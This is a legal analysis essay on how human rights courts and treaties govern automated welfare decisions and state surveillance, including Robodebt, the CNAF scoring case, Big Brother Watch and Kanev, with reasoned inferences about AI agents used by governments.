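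The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, so the minimum payments alone total more than €1.2 billion.

Dutch judges could have tested the childcare law against the ECHR, but the country's highest administrative court interpreted the law as requiring full repayment and reversed that interpretation only in October 2019. Parents could not challenge the risk model in the meantime because they didn't know about it. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for using nationality data in an unlawful and discriminatory way. The fine was imposed under data protection law, which is more specific than the ECHR and has its own regulator.

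### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used arithmetic simple enough for anyone to check. The government took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported when claiming benefits. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then claimed unemployment benefit, the calculation gave them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the ones when they earned nothing, and so produced a debt. The person then had to prove that the debt was wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

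The scheme claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and the government collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. It has repaid that money and cancelled the remaining debts. A class action added A$112 million in compensation in 2021, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

Australia had ratified the ICCPR and the UN's treaty on social rights, but no federal statute lets people sue under either. Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had seized, challenged her debt under ordinary social security law, which did not allow officials to establish a debt from averaged income alone. The government conceded the point in November 2019, days after announcing that it would stop relying on averaging alone. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, investigated the scheme afterwards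 and reported in 2023.

An AI agent that reads actual payslips could avoid the averaging mistake, but it would not fix the deeper failure, which was that officials kept raising debts despite legal advice that the method was unlawful.

### France: a score that changed during the lawsuit

The French family benefits fund, the CNAF, scores households by how likely it is to have overpaid them, and local offices use the scores to decide whom to check. In October 2024, 15 organisations led by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net challenged the practice at the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Ten more joined in January 2026, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (La Quadrature du Net, 2026). The challenge relies mainly on data protection and discrimination law, and the organisations want the judges to refer it to the Court of Justice of the EU.

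La Quadrature du Net says that an internal CNAF study from 2025 recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects. The fund's ethics committee noted that the model leaves out sensitive variables such as gender and nationality (Cnaf (2025)). Leaving them out helps to answer a claim of direct discrimination, but not one of indirect discrimination, since the model can use other facts, such as single parenthood, that are more common in some groups.

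The CNAF has a better answer to the complaint that it looks for overpayments and ignores underpayments. By its own figures, claimants or local offices eventually correct 90% of underpayments but only 40% of overpayments. This justifies looking harder for overpayments, but it doesn't justify any particular way of choosing whom to check.

The system also changed while the case was under way. The CNAF began using a new model in January 2026 and published its source code on 15 January. Five days later it was still defending the secrecy of the current code in court, according to a filing by La Quadrature du Net. The claimants then asked for the 2018 version, which the CNAF was using when it made the decision they are challenging. This problem would be worse with AI agents whose models change often.

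The written stage was due to end in January 2026, and the claimants expected a public hearing in the spring, according to a statement by the trade union Solidaires (2026). The Conseil d'État does not appear to have ruled yet.

### Spain: the right to see the code

BOSCO is a Spanish government program that decides who gets a discount on electricity bills. The power company enters an applicant's details, and BOSCO returns a green or red flag, which the company has to follow. BOSCO generally gives no reason for a refusal. In 2019, the transparency group Civio reported that errors in the program were keeping eligible people from the discount (*Towards transparency of automated decisions*). Civio gave widows as one example in court.

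Civio asked for the source code in 2018. The government refused, citing intellectual property and the risk of cyberattacks, and two courts agreed. Spain's Supreme Court reversed them in September 2025 (*Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*). It reasoned that the code translates legal rules into instructions, so only the code can show whether the program follows the law. An error in an automated system also repeats in every similar case. Publishing code always carries some security risk, so if that risk were enough to justify refusal, the right of access would be meaningless for software. The government can still protect itself by, for example, making Civio sign a confidentiality agreement.

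The judgment rests mainly on Spain's constitution and transparency law. The treaties played a supporting role, through the right to freedom of expression rather than the right to privacy. The judges cited the Human Rights Committee's view that freedom of expression under the ICCPR includes access to information held by public bodies. They also applied *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary* (2016), in which the Strasbourg Court recognised a more limited right of access under Article 10 of the ECHR. That right depends on the purpose of the request, the public interest of the information, whether the person asking acts as a public watchdog, and whether the information is ready and available. Civio met all four conditions. An ordinary claimant asking about their own bill would have had a weaker case under Article 10, but Spanish law does not require applicants to be watchdogs.

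The ruling may help less with AI agents. The Spanish state owned BOSCO and had written it for a public purpose, which weakened its intellectual property argument. A company that sells the same model to banks and airlines would have a stronger argument. The code of an agent built on a language model also reveals little about how the agent will treat a widow's application. The equivalent of BOSCO's code would be the agent's instructions, the databases it may open, the rules it receives and the results of tests on sample cases. An agency could disclose most of this without revealing the supplier's model.

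Civio still did not have the code at the end of 2025.

### Britain, Denmark and Sweden

Britain's best-known ruling on automated benefit calculations did not depend on a treaty either. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for four single mothers whose monthly pay sometimes arrived twice in one assessment period. When that happened, the universal credit system counted both payments as one month's earnings and cut their benefit. The court held that it was irrational for the ministry not to fix this.

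No British court seems to have ruled on whether the ministry's fraud-detection models are lawful. Campaigners obtained an internal assessment of one model, which found that outcomes differed by age, disability, marital status and nationality. In November 2024, Amnesty International and journalists published critical investigations of welfare fraud models in Denmark and Sweden, but no court in either country appears to have ruled on the models.

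### Ferrieri and Bonassisa: software and bank records

The European Court of Human Rights' most useful recent judgment for welfare agencies, *Case of Ferrieri and Bonassisa v. Italy* (2026), concerns tax. Matteo Ferrieri and Ornella Bonassisa learned from their banks that the Italian tax authority had requested their account details and transaction histories, covering one year for Ferrieri and two for Bonassisa. The Court found that the law behind these requests violated Article 8, and its judgment became final on 11 May.

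Italy lost because its law had two gaps, even though states have a wide margin of appreciation for purely financial data. The Court also accepted that the authority need not warn taxpayers or get a judge's permission before looking at their accounts.

The statutes let officials access accounts to check whether people had met their tax obligations, a purpose that could justify looking at anyone's account. Published circulars contained more specific criteria, such as a large mismatch between someone's finances and their declared income. The Court would accept criteria in circulars only if they bound the authority. These did not, because Italian judges had ruled that an authorisation to access an account did not need to contain reasons, so officials never had to show that they had followed the criteria.

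**Nobody could review the search in time.** A taxpayer could go to the tax courts only if the search led to a tax demand, which might come years later. Italy gave no example of a successful claim in the civil courts. The official who handles taxpayers' complaints could only make recommendations.

The Court told Italy to change its law and practice but awarded the applicants no damages. Two judges dissented because the applicants had gone to Strasbourg without first going to any Italian court. Ferrieri had applied only eight days after his bank notified him.

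The European Court of Human Rights ruling still allows Italy's tax authority to search bank accounts, even secretly at first, if binding rules set out when it can do so, an official records why, and an independent body can review the search afterwards. Tax Justice Network's *The European Court of Human Rights has upheld the weaponisation of privacy* (2026) overstates the restriction when it complains that the ruling prevented the authority from accessing bank data.

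Applying this to a benefits agency is a fairly safe inference, since looking at bank records interferes with privacy whoever does it. A law that lets an agency's AI agent open accounts "to verify eligibility" would have much the same defect as the Italian statutes. The agency would need to publish binding criteria and have the agent or an official record which criterion each search met. Software can easily keep this record. The review is harder to provide, because it must also be available to people whose accounts the agent searched without finding anything, and most of them will never know about the search. Britain's new power to make banks check the accounts of benefit claimants may become an early test.

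### Why social rights are harder to enforce

The treaties that deal most directly with benefits have played almost no part in these cases. Article 9 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966), which has more than 170 states parties, recognises "the right of everyone to social security". In General Comment 19 (2007), the treaty's committee said that a state may withdraw, reduce or suspend a benefit only on reasonable grounds in national law and with due process, including reasonable notice, full information and a legal remedy.

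Those rules fit an AI agent well, but claimants can rarely enforce them. The covenant obliges states to realise its rights progressively, as far as their resources allow, and courts often consider this too vague to apply. Even Dutch judges have generally declined to apply Article 9 directly. Only about 30 states, not including Britain or Australia, let individuals complain to the committee, and its findings are not binding.

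Claimants occasionally win before the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. In *Trujillo Calero v. Ecuador* (2018), the committee found a violation where the authorities had accepted a woman's pension contributions for years before telling her that an earlier gap had ended her membership. An AI agent that finds an old mistake in someone's file could easily raise the same issue.

The European Social Charter (1961, revised in 1996) protects social security in Article 12 and social assistance for people in need in Article 13. Each state chooses, within limits, which articles to accept. Individuals cannot bring complaints, but trade unions and certain other organisations can do so against the 16 states that have agreed to this. These complaints do not lead to a binding judgment. France is one of the 16, so French unions could in principle bring a complaint about the CNAF's scoring.

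Claimants therefore do better if they can present a social right as a civil one. The ECHR does not oblige a state to pay benefits, but once national law grants someone a benefit, the Strasbourg Court treats it as a possession under Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 to the ECHR, which protects property. In *Čakarević v. Croatia* (2018), the Court found that Croatia had violated this article by requiring an unemployed woman in poor health to repay benefits it had paid her by mistake. Article 6, the right to a fair hearing, also covers most benefit disputes.

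### An invented example: a benefit stopped on a Friday

In this invented case, a woman in a European country outside the EU receives a disability benefit of €900 a month, her only income. She loses it if she spends more than 28 days abroad. The country is bound by the ECHR and its first protocol, by the ICCPR, and by the covenant on social rights.

A benefits agency's AI agent checks a claimant's border and bank records. The records show that she flew to Portugal on 3 March, with no return journey, and that her card was used in Porto until 9 April, 37 days later. On a Friday evening, the agent suspends her benefit and sends her a message that her "circumstances have changed". In fact she came home after 12 days, but her return was missed because a border officer misspelt her name, and she had left the card with her sick mother.

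| Safeguard | What the agency should do | Rule that requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell her before it stops the money, and give her time to reply | Article 9 of the social rights covenant, as General Comment 19 interprets it |
| Reasons | State the 28-day rule, the dates and the records it used | Article 6 of the ECHR and Article 1 of Protocol No. 1, because she cannot contest the decision otherwise |
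| Human review | Have an official with the power to restore the benefit consider her reply | Article 9 of Convention 108+ and Article 15 of the AI Convention, neither of which is in force |
| Appeal | Let her go to an independent tribunal that can examine the facts and restore the money | Article 6 of the ECHR and Article 14 of the ICCPR |

The right to appeal has the firmest legal basis and human review the weakest. The European Court of Human Rights generally accepts an administrative decision that falls short of Article 6 of the European Convention if a tribunal can later reconsider it fully. A welfare agency could therefore let an AI agent suspend benefits by itself and still comply with Article 6. EU data protection law is stricter. It prohibits decisions with serious effects that are based solely on automated processing, unless an exception with safeguards applies. In 2023 the Court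 of Justice of the EU held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if others rely heavily on the score.

She needs to know which dates and card payments the agent relied on. She can then refute the decision with a coach ticket and a note from her mother, so the agency doesn't have to explain how its language model works. But if the agent had only picked her out for investigation because her records resembled those of people who had committed fraud, she would have no particular fact to disprove, and would depend on the kind of independent testing that SyRI lacked.

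The agency must justify the bank search separately from its decision to stop her benefit. After *Ferrieri*, she could argue that the agency must show which binding criterion allowed the agent to access her account, and that a tribunal must be able to review the search even if she gets her benefit back. The agency did not have to warn her about the search, but that does not justify stopping her benefit without warning.

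The claimant's most urgent problem is the wait for a tribunal hearing. No treaty gives her a clear right to be paid during that time. Her best precedent is *Moskal v. Poland* (2009), where the European Court of Human Rights found a violation after the authorities withdrew a woman's pension, her only income, almost overnight. The authorities had granted that pension by mistake, so a claimant who was entitled to her benefit all along should have a stronger case. Paying the claimant for another 14 days while she replied would have cost the agency about €420.

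## Intelligence and state surveillance

People whose messages an intelligence service reads usually never find out, so they can rarely prove it. The Strasbourg Court therefore often lets them challenge the surveillance law itself, and asks whether the law's safeguards would prevent abuse. The usual Article 8 test applies, even in national security cases. The leading judgments, from 2021, concern bulk interception. None of the cases in this section involved an AI agent.

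### What the British and Swedish services did

After Edward Snowden leaked documents about American and British surveillance in 2013, campaign groups, journalists and others complained about Britain's tapping of undersea internet cables. The European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) describes two systems at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. One compared traffic with a list of "simple selectors", such as a known target's email address, and automatically discarded whatever didn't match. The other ran complex queries to produce an index, and analysts could open only the items on it. GCHQ lacked the capacity to read everything it could intercept, and its analysts opened very little of what the selectors caught.

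On the same day, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021). Centrum för rättvisa, a foundation that communicated daily with people in Sweden and abroad, feared that Swedish signals intelligence had intercepted or would intercept its messages. The Court noted that at least seven European states officially ran bulk interception at the time.

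The Court did not object to bulk interception as such. It gave states a wide margin of appreciation in deciding whether they need it to protect national security, but a narrower one in operating it.

### Four stages and eight matters

The Court divided bulk interception into four stages and held that Article 8 applies to all of them. The last column of the table is inference.

| Stage | In the Court's model | What an AI agent might change |
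|---|---|---|
| Collection | The service intercepts traffic and keeps some of it | Probably little |
| Search | Mostly automated systems apply selectors or complex queries | The agent invents new queries as it works |
| Examination | An analyst sees the material for the first time | The agent has already read and summarised it |
| Use | The service keeps the results, writes reports and shares them | The agent drafts the reports and sends them |

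The interference with privacy grows as surveillance progresses. Collecting a message and immediately discarding it is not particularly serious. Safeguards are needed most when the intelligence service analyses information about a particular person or an analyst examines what someone wrote.

The Court therefore required "end-to-end safeguards". The service must assess at each stage whether its measures are necessary and proportionate. An independent body must authorise the operation at the start, an independent authority must supervise it, and there must be an independent review afterwards. The authorising body need not be a court, but it must be independent of the executive and must know the operation's purpose and which communication routes the service plans to tap.

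National law must clearly define eight matters:

1. The grounds for authorising bulk interception.
2. The circumstances in which the service may intercept a person's communications.
3. The procedure for authorisation.
4. The procedures for selecting, examining and using the material.
5. The precautions for sharing it.
6. The limits on how long interception and storage may last, and the rules on erasure.
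7. The supervision by an independent authority, including its powers when the service breaks the rules.
8. The independent review after the event, including the reviewer's powers.

The Court judges the system as a whole, so a strong safeguard can make up for a weak one. Britain lost its case because a minister authorised the interception warrants, the applications did not state what categories of selectors the service would use, and analysts could search for an identifiable person without prior internal approval. Its grounds for interception were also fairly broad, but that alone would not have lost it the case.

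The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Sweden by 15 votes to 2 over its safeguards for bulk signals-intelligence gathering, according to the court's press release *Insufficient safeguards in bulk signals-intelligence gathering risked arbitrariness and abuse* (2021). Swedish law had no clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data, and it did not require the authorities to consider people's privacy before sending intelligence abroad. The inspectorate that reviewed the system also had a supervisory role in it, and it did not give reasons for its decisions.

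Voorhoof (2021), in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*, points out that Britain had by then replaced the law in question with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which the Court did not examine. Under that Act, a judicial commissioner must also approve a minister's bulk warrant.

Some critics called the two judgments the "grand normalization of mass surveillance", and Verfassungsblog's *Big Brother’s Little, More Dangerous Brother* (2021) describes this as more accurate than calling them a win for privacy. The critics are partly right, because a government that follows the Court's list can keep intercepting on the same scale. But the list restricts what an intelligence service may do with the material, and those restrictions matter more once software can read all of it.

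### If an agent reads everything

Suppose an intelligence service takes two million emails from a cable in one night. An AI agent reads every email in full, writes two sentences about each sender, and recommends 300 emails to an analyst. Has the service seriously intruded on the privacy of only the people who sent those 300 emails, or of everyone who sent an email?

The British government would presumably say 300, because it argued in *Big Brother Watch* that meaningful interference could occur only when the service selected a message for examination. Most people suffer no consequences from a program reading their messages unless an official learns something and acts on it. The Court's model gives this argument some support, because it treats automated searching as an earlier and less intrusive stage than examination. An agent might even protect privacy by recognising that an email about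 a "bomb" is a review of a bad film, when a keyword search would have passed it to an analyst.

The opposing argument is that the agent has already done the analyst's work. A selector shows only that an address appears in a message, but a summary can record that the sender is ill, having an affair or planning to join a strike, and the service can search those summaries for years. The agent also removes a practical limit. GCHQ used to have too few analysts to read everything, which protected most people whatever the law allowed.

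In these judgments, the European Court of Human Rights clearly rejected the claim that nothing meaningful happens until a human looks at the data. As in *S. and Marper*, it held that it makes no difference if only a computer can read what is stored. The judgments are less clear about how serious the agent's reading would be. The passage on when safeguards matter most mentions an analyst only in connection with examining content, so one could argue that software can also "analyse" information about a person. That argument relies heavily on one sentence, since the judges were describing systems in which people did most of the analysis.

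A later European Court of Human Rights case about undercover officers, *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria* (2026), provides a better argument. The court confirmed that the necessary safeguards depend on how far a technique intrudes on people's rights, not on its technical definition. If an AI agent writes and keeps a summary of someone's private life, the state has learned much of what an analyst would have told it. The strictest safeguards should therefore apply before the agent starts reading. If the agent immediately discards an email and keeps no notes, the government has a much better case for treating the reading as an automated search.

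The Court has not yet tested this inference, partly because it has not ruled on the merits of complaints about French scanning algorithms. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) observes that the Grand Chamber stopped treating access to intercepted data as "a separate and further interference" and made it part of one gradual process. A government could use this change to argue that an agent's reading needs no separate justification. But the Court still requires an assessment of necessity at each stage, so the change in terminology may make little practical difference.

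### Approving searches that an agent invents

The rules on selectors may be harder for an AI agent to meet than the rules on reading. The Court accepted that a service often cannot list every selector when it applies for authorisation, but the authorisation must at least identify the types or categories of selector. An instruction to "find anyone planning to attack the power grid" does not do this. The service could instead authorise searches for the contacts of known suspects and for people who have bought certain equipment, and prevent the agent from running any others.

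The rules are stricter for a selector linked to an identifiable person. Before using one, the service must justify it, record the justification and have someone verify that justification separately and objectively. Suppose an AI agent examines one suspect's messages and proposes to search for 900 of his contacts. At five minutes each, a reviewer would need 75 hours to check them, and the agent might propose thousands more in that time.

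The service would be tempted to approve the contacts in batches or have a second AI agent check them. The Court did not say that the verifier must be human, but an agent built on the same model might well make the same mistakes and so be a poor independent check. A limit of, say, 20 new people per request would slow the agent but give the reviewer a realistic task.

The European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's rules for requesting intelligence from foreign services by 12 votes to 5, according to its press release *UK surveillance regime* (2021). The requirements are stricter when a state shares material from its own bulk interception. National law must specify when it may do so, and the state must make sure that the recipient can store the material securely and restrict its further disclosure. Confidential journalistic material needs extra protection, and the transfers need independent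 control. At least 39 European states had intelligence-sharing agreements or could make them, according to the court. An AI agent that emails its summaries to a foreign partner without independent control would be difficult to reconcile with these rules.

### Encryption and direct access

*Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) concerned messages a private company held. Russian law required messaging services to keep the contents of all communications for six months and data about them, such as who contacted whom, for a year. They also had to give the security services access and help them decrypt messages. In 2017 the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, ordered Telegram to help decrypt the communications of six phone numbers it linked to terrorism suspects.

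Telegram's "secret chats" use end-to-end encryption, so only the users' devices hold the keys. The company said it could not comply without weakening the encryption for everyone. A Telegram user, Anton Podchasov, challenged the law at the European Court of Human Rights. The government pointed to a terrorist attack in St Petersburg that year and said the attackers had used secret chats to coordinate it from abroad.

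The Court found a violation of Article 8. The storage covered everyone, including people not suspected of any crime. The security services also had direct remote access to the data and did not have to show the provider a court order, so they could obtain it without judicial approval. The Court held that requiring Telegram to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate because it risked weakening the protection of all users. It did not rule out every method of reading an encrypted message, and it noted calls for alternatives that leave encryption intact for everyone else.

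By inference, giving an AI agent a permanent login to a phone company's records would raise much the same objection as Russia's direct access. Instead, the company, or a separate system that the intelligence service doesn't control, could check for a court order before giving the agent access.

Encryption limits what an AI agent can read, but usually doesn't hide data about who contacted whom and when. In *Big Brother Watch*, the Court was not persuaded that collecting such data in bulk is necessarily less intrusive than collecting content, because the data can reveal people's movements, habits and social networks. An AI agent that is good at finding patterns would make this concern more serious.

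Poland required a court order for wiretaps but still lost *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland* (2024). The applicants, a lawyer and four people from campaign groups, complained that people who suspected secret surveillance had no remedy. The European Court of Human Rights' *Right to respect for private life of applicants who complained* (2024) reports that the Court found three violations of Article 8. The violations concerned covert surveillance such as wiretapping, the retention of communications data for possible later use, and surveillance under an anti-terrorism law.

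EDRi's *Secret surveillance in Poland violates citizens’ privacy rights* reports that Polish courts approved as many as 99% of wiretap requests, and that police access to phone billing and location data had no external oversight. A high approval rate proves little by itself, since the police may apply only when they have a strong case. But it would be more worrying if an AI agent drafted the applications, because the police could send a judge many more of them, all well written, and the judge would have less time to check the facts in each one.

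### Bulgaria's "agents on cover"

*Green Alliance v. Bulgaria* concerns human agents. Bulgaria's State Agency for National Security can place its officers in private organisations as "agents on cover", who use their real names and conceal only whom they work for. Until 2018 the organisation had to consent. The agency proposed removing this condition because, it said, the procedure was slow and some organisations' heads were unwilling to cooperate. The government agreed but exempted lawyers in private practice after the bar objected.

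Green Alliance, an environmental association, challenged Bulgaria's rules on undercover officers without evidence that anyone had infiltrated it. The government argued that using these officers was not covert surveillance, partly because they could not use recording equipment. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed, since an officer working inside the association could read its correspondence and spend long periods in its offices. The mere existence of the rules interfered with the association's rights, because they could apply to any organisation in Bulgaria and there was no effective remedy.

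The Court found a violation in February 2026, and the judgment became final in May. The grounds for using the officers were broad, and the agency's head decided on each deployment without outside approval and without having to weigh the effect on people's privacy. There were no time limits, no effective supervision and no remedy. The Court knew of no abuse, but gave this little weight because the deployments were secret.

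Any lesson for software is an inference. The closest comparison is an AI assistant that takes notes at an association's meetings and secretly sends information to the security service. As with the Bulgarian officers, the members would know about the assistant but not about its link to the service. The service could not avoid Article 8 by calling the assistant an office tool. Time limits would probably matter even more than for human officers, who need a salary, because a forgotten assistant could keep sending information for years at almost no cost.

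The comparison is weaker for an agent that searches the service's own databases, because it does not deceive anyone into talking to it. But the Court's objections to open-ended deployment and a lack of supervision would still be relevant.

### A file that the agency will not confirm

In 2021 Bulgaria's interior minister revealed that several authorities had intercepted the communications of politicians and activists who had joined anti-government protests. Krasimir Kanev, who chaired the human rights group Bulgarian Helsinki Committee, asked a security agency whether it had gathered intelligence on him or the group. The agency refused to say, and the Bulgarian courts upheld the refusal without asking to see any file.

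The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 8 in *Kanev and Bulgarian Helsinki Committee v. Bulgaria* (2026). It accepted that a security agency may need to keep a file and its existence secret, and Kanev did not win a right to see his file or know whether one exists. However, the Court held that refusing to confirm or deny that a file exists was itself an interference, so someone independent had to be able to check on Kanev's behalf. The Court ruled in April 2026 by five votes to two, according to The Sofia Globe's *No effective safeguards in processing of data by Bulgaria’s intelligence services*. The case does not appear to have gone to the Grand Chamber.

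That body must be sufficiently independent and follow a fair procedure. It must be able to obtain all relevant material, assess whether the processing complies with the ECHR, and issue binding decisions with reasons. Bulgaria's surveillance oversight bureau fell well short of these requirements. It asked five authorities in writing whether they had used special surveillance methods against Kanev, and read their replies, two of which were classified. It then told him it had found no sign of unlawful use. It lacked unrestricted access to the agency's material and could not order the agency to destroy anything.

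The two dissenting judges thought the case was inadmissible because Kanev had asked about intelligence methods, not about his own data. They also worried that the majority had mixed data protection law with the separate rules on intelligence oversight. Their reading of Kanev's request is reasonable, but the agency itself had directed him to the data access procedure, so it seems harsh to blame him for using it. The Court awarded no damages and only €205.56 in costs.

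If an AI agent had written a profile of Kanev, "all relevant material" should, by inference, include the agent's notes, queries and instructions. A reviewer who saw only the finished profile might miss that the agent had relied on a false rumour. The reviewer would also need staff who understand such systems. The Court quoted a warning from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, that a body without the expertise to evaluate security data does not provide an effective remedy.

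The same passage contains a warning about safeguards that look good on paper. In *Leander v. Sweden* (1987), the Court accepted Sweden's system for checking people's security files. Later official inquiries found that none of the controls had worked properly, because those responsible for each assumed the others were working.

### Colombia and the right to control one's data

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in October 2023, when it held Colombia responsible for violating many rights of members of the José Alvear Restrepo Lawyers' Collective, including the right to privacy. The collective represents victims of human rights abuses in Colombia. From the 1990s, Colombian intelligence agencies monitored its members and collected information about their work, movements and families. Some members received threats and went into exile.

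The Inter-American Court of Human Rights also recognised informational self-determination, a person's right to control their own data, as a separate right under the American Convention. People can ask what data the authorities hold about them, where it came from and how they use it, and can seek to have it corrected or deleted. This applies to intelligence files too. The state may withhold information to protect national security, but it needs a legal basis and must justify the restriction.

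The Court also required intelligence work to meet a test close to the one in Article 8 of the ECHR. A judge must authorise the surveillance of communications and define its scope and duration. Intelligence services also need a judge's permission to obtain personal data from private companies. They must keep records of their activities, and an independent civilian body must oversee them.

| Question | Strasbourg Court | Inter-American Court |
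|---|---|---|
| Who must authorise interception? | For bulk interception, an independent body, not necessarily a judge | A judge |
| Can people see their intelligence files? | Not necessarily, if an independent body can check for them | Yes in principle, with justified exceptions |
| How detailed are the rules on bulk interception? | Very, from collection to sharing | Much less, because the case concerned identifiable lawyers |

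The Inter-American Court is therefore more demanding about authorisation and access. A government could argue that the Court's rules responded to the persecution of particular people and don't fit a system that filters foreign internet traffic. The wording about surveillance of communications is broad enough to make this hard to argue, but the Court has not yet applied it to a cable-tapping programme. The Strasbourg Court's model is more useful to a supervisor who wants to know which of an agent's steps to inspect.

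Suppose an agent misreads a sarcastic message and writes in a woman's file that she supports violence. In Colombia she could ask for the file, and the state would have to justify refusing. If she saw it, she could explain that the message was sarcastic. In Bulgaria the ECHR would entitle her to an independent check, but the reviewer might have to recognise the sarcasm without her help.

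## Getting a case heard and a judgment obeyed

Most complaints to the Strasbourg Court fail before any judge considers whether the government violated a right. In 2025 the Court disposed of 38,573 applications but gave judgment on only 7,011 of them, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026). It rejected most of the others and removed the rest from its list, for example after a settlement. Applicants who get a judgment usually win. The Court found at least one violation in 816 of that year's 914 judgments, many of which covered several applications, according to the Council of Europe's *The European Court of Human Rights publishes its annual report* (2026).

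### Finding out, and counting as a victim

A claimant first has to learn that the authorities used AI. Shaun Thompson found out because officers stopped him in the street, and the Italian taxpayers in *Ferrieri* found out from their banks. If an AI agent reads someone's file and sets it aside, that person will normally not be told.

Proving a case can be easier than it seems, because groups that collect similar cases can help. OVD-Info, a Russian group that works with people prosecuted for protesting, notes that in *Glukhin* the Court relied partly on the group's own report when it accepted that the police had used facial recognition.

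The claimant must also be a victim, which normally rules out a challenge to a law in the abstract. The European Court of Human Rights relaxed this requirement for secret surveillance in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015). Zakharov, a publisher, complained that Russian law made mobile phone operators install equipment that let the security services listen to anyone's calls. Russian courts had dismissed his claim because he could not prove that anyone had listened to his own. The European Court accepted him as a victim and found a violation of Article 8.

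Under the *Zakharov* rule, the Court considers whether the law could affect the claimant, either because they belong to a group it targets or because it covers everyone who uses a service. It then considers whether the country offers an effective remedy. If not, the claimant need not show any particular risk of surveillance. If so, the claimant must show that their personal situation puts them potentially at risk.

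By inference, a car owner could challenge a law that let a police AI agent secretly search everyone's vehicle records, provided national remedies were poor. It is less clear that the rule would help people whose bank records were searched by a benefits agency's AI agent. The agency would argue that this is not secret surveillance and that claimants can appeal against its decisions, but people it made no decision about would have nothing to appeal.

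### National courts first

Applicants must use the effective remedies in their own country before they apply to the Strasbourg Court, and must raise their ECHR complaint in those national proceedings, at least in substance. They then have four months from the final national decision to apply, down from six months until February 2022. The time limit normally keeps running if the application form is incomplete. In 2025 the Court's staff closed about 8,300 files before they reached a judge, 93% of them because the application did not meet the formal requirements.

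The most important challenge so far to algorithmic surveillance failed because applicants must go to national courts first. A French law of July 2015 allowed the intelligence services to install devices on telecommunications networks to run algorithms that scan for terrorism. Privacy International's *Association Confraternelle de la Judiciaire v France* calls these devices "black boxes", and the EU's Court of Justice considered the algorithms in *La Quadrature du Net*. Journalists, lawyers and their professional bodies made 14 applications against this and the law's other surveillance powers, the first on the day the law took effect in October 2015.

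Twelve of the applicants had used no French remedy. The other two, journalists who wrote for *Le Monde*, had asked the surveillance regulator and then the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, to check whether anyone was monitoring them unlawfully. The Conseil d'État replied that it had checked and that no action was necessary. Neither journalist had mentioned the ECHR.

In *Association confraternelle de la presse judiciaire c. France* (December 2024), the European Court of Human Rights rejected all 14 applications, holding that the Conseil d'État offered an effective remedy. Its specialised judges can read secret files, raise points the claimant has missed, cancel an authorisation, order the destruction of data and award compensation. If the surveillance was lawful, they do not tell the claimant that it took place, but the Court accepted that secrecy sometimes requires this.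 The applicants argued that they had been bound to lose before the Conseil d'État. The Court answered that the Conseil d'État had not yet decided any such case when the first twelve applied to it in Strasbourg, and that doubts about a remedy do not excuse a failure to try it.

The decision leaves open whether the scanning complies with the ECHR and whether someone is a victim merely because an algorithm scans everyone's data. France argued that its surveillance was targeted, and the applicants replied that the algorithms were not targeted, but the Court found it unnecessary to decide.

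The reasoning is fairly conventional, but the delay is hard to defend. The Court could have seen from the first twelve applications that nobody had gone to a French court, yet it took nine years to reject them for that reason. In October 2024 it had rejected two complaints for the same reason, both about French police extracting data from EncroChat, an encrypted phone network with more than 66,000 handsets. The European Court of Human Rights' *Inadmissibility decision concerning France* (2024) summarises the EncroChat case.

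The requirement to exhaust domestic remedies is a bigger obstacle in countries where those remedies are good. Of 35 European states that the Court compared, only France, Ireland, Serbia, Slovenia and the United Kingdom let people ask a court afterwards to check suspected surveillance. In the other 30, a claimant has a better argument for going directly to Strasbourg. A French claimant who suspects that an AI agent has read their messages should go to the regulator and then the Conseil d'État, and cite Article 8 in both.

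### How long it takes

| Case | Starting point | Application | Outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *S. and Marper* | Arrest, January 2001 | August 2004 | Judgment, December 2008 | Almost 8 years |
| *Roman Zakharov* | Lawsuit in Russia, December 2003 | October 2006 | Judgment, December 2015 | 12 years |
| *Big Brother Watch* | Snowden's leaks, June 2013 | September 2013 | Final judgment, May 2021 | Almost 8 years |
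| French algorithms | New law, July 2015 | October 2015 | Rejection, December 2024 | Over 9 years |
| *Glukhin* | Protest, August 2019 | January 2020 | Judgment, July 2023 | Almost 4 years |

Even *Glukhin*, the quickest of these cases, took longer than a typical AI model stays in use. OpenAI released both GPT-3 and GPT-4 between Glukhin's protest and the judgment in his favour. Developers now release new models several times a year and often withdraw old ones within two years, so the Court would almost certainly be judging an agent that was no longer in use.

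That matters less if the complaint is about the rules for using the agent, because rules usually last longer than models. But even the rules may be replaced before the Court gives judgment. In 2008 the Court ruled against Britain in *Liberty and Others* over the interception of messages in the 1990s, but Parliament had replaced the statute in 2000, according to the legal database Lexploria. *Big Brother Watch* was about the new statute, which Parliament had also replaced by the time of the judgment.

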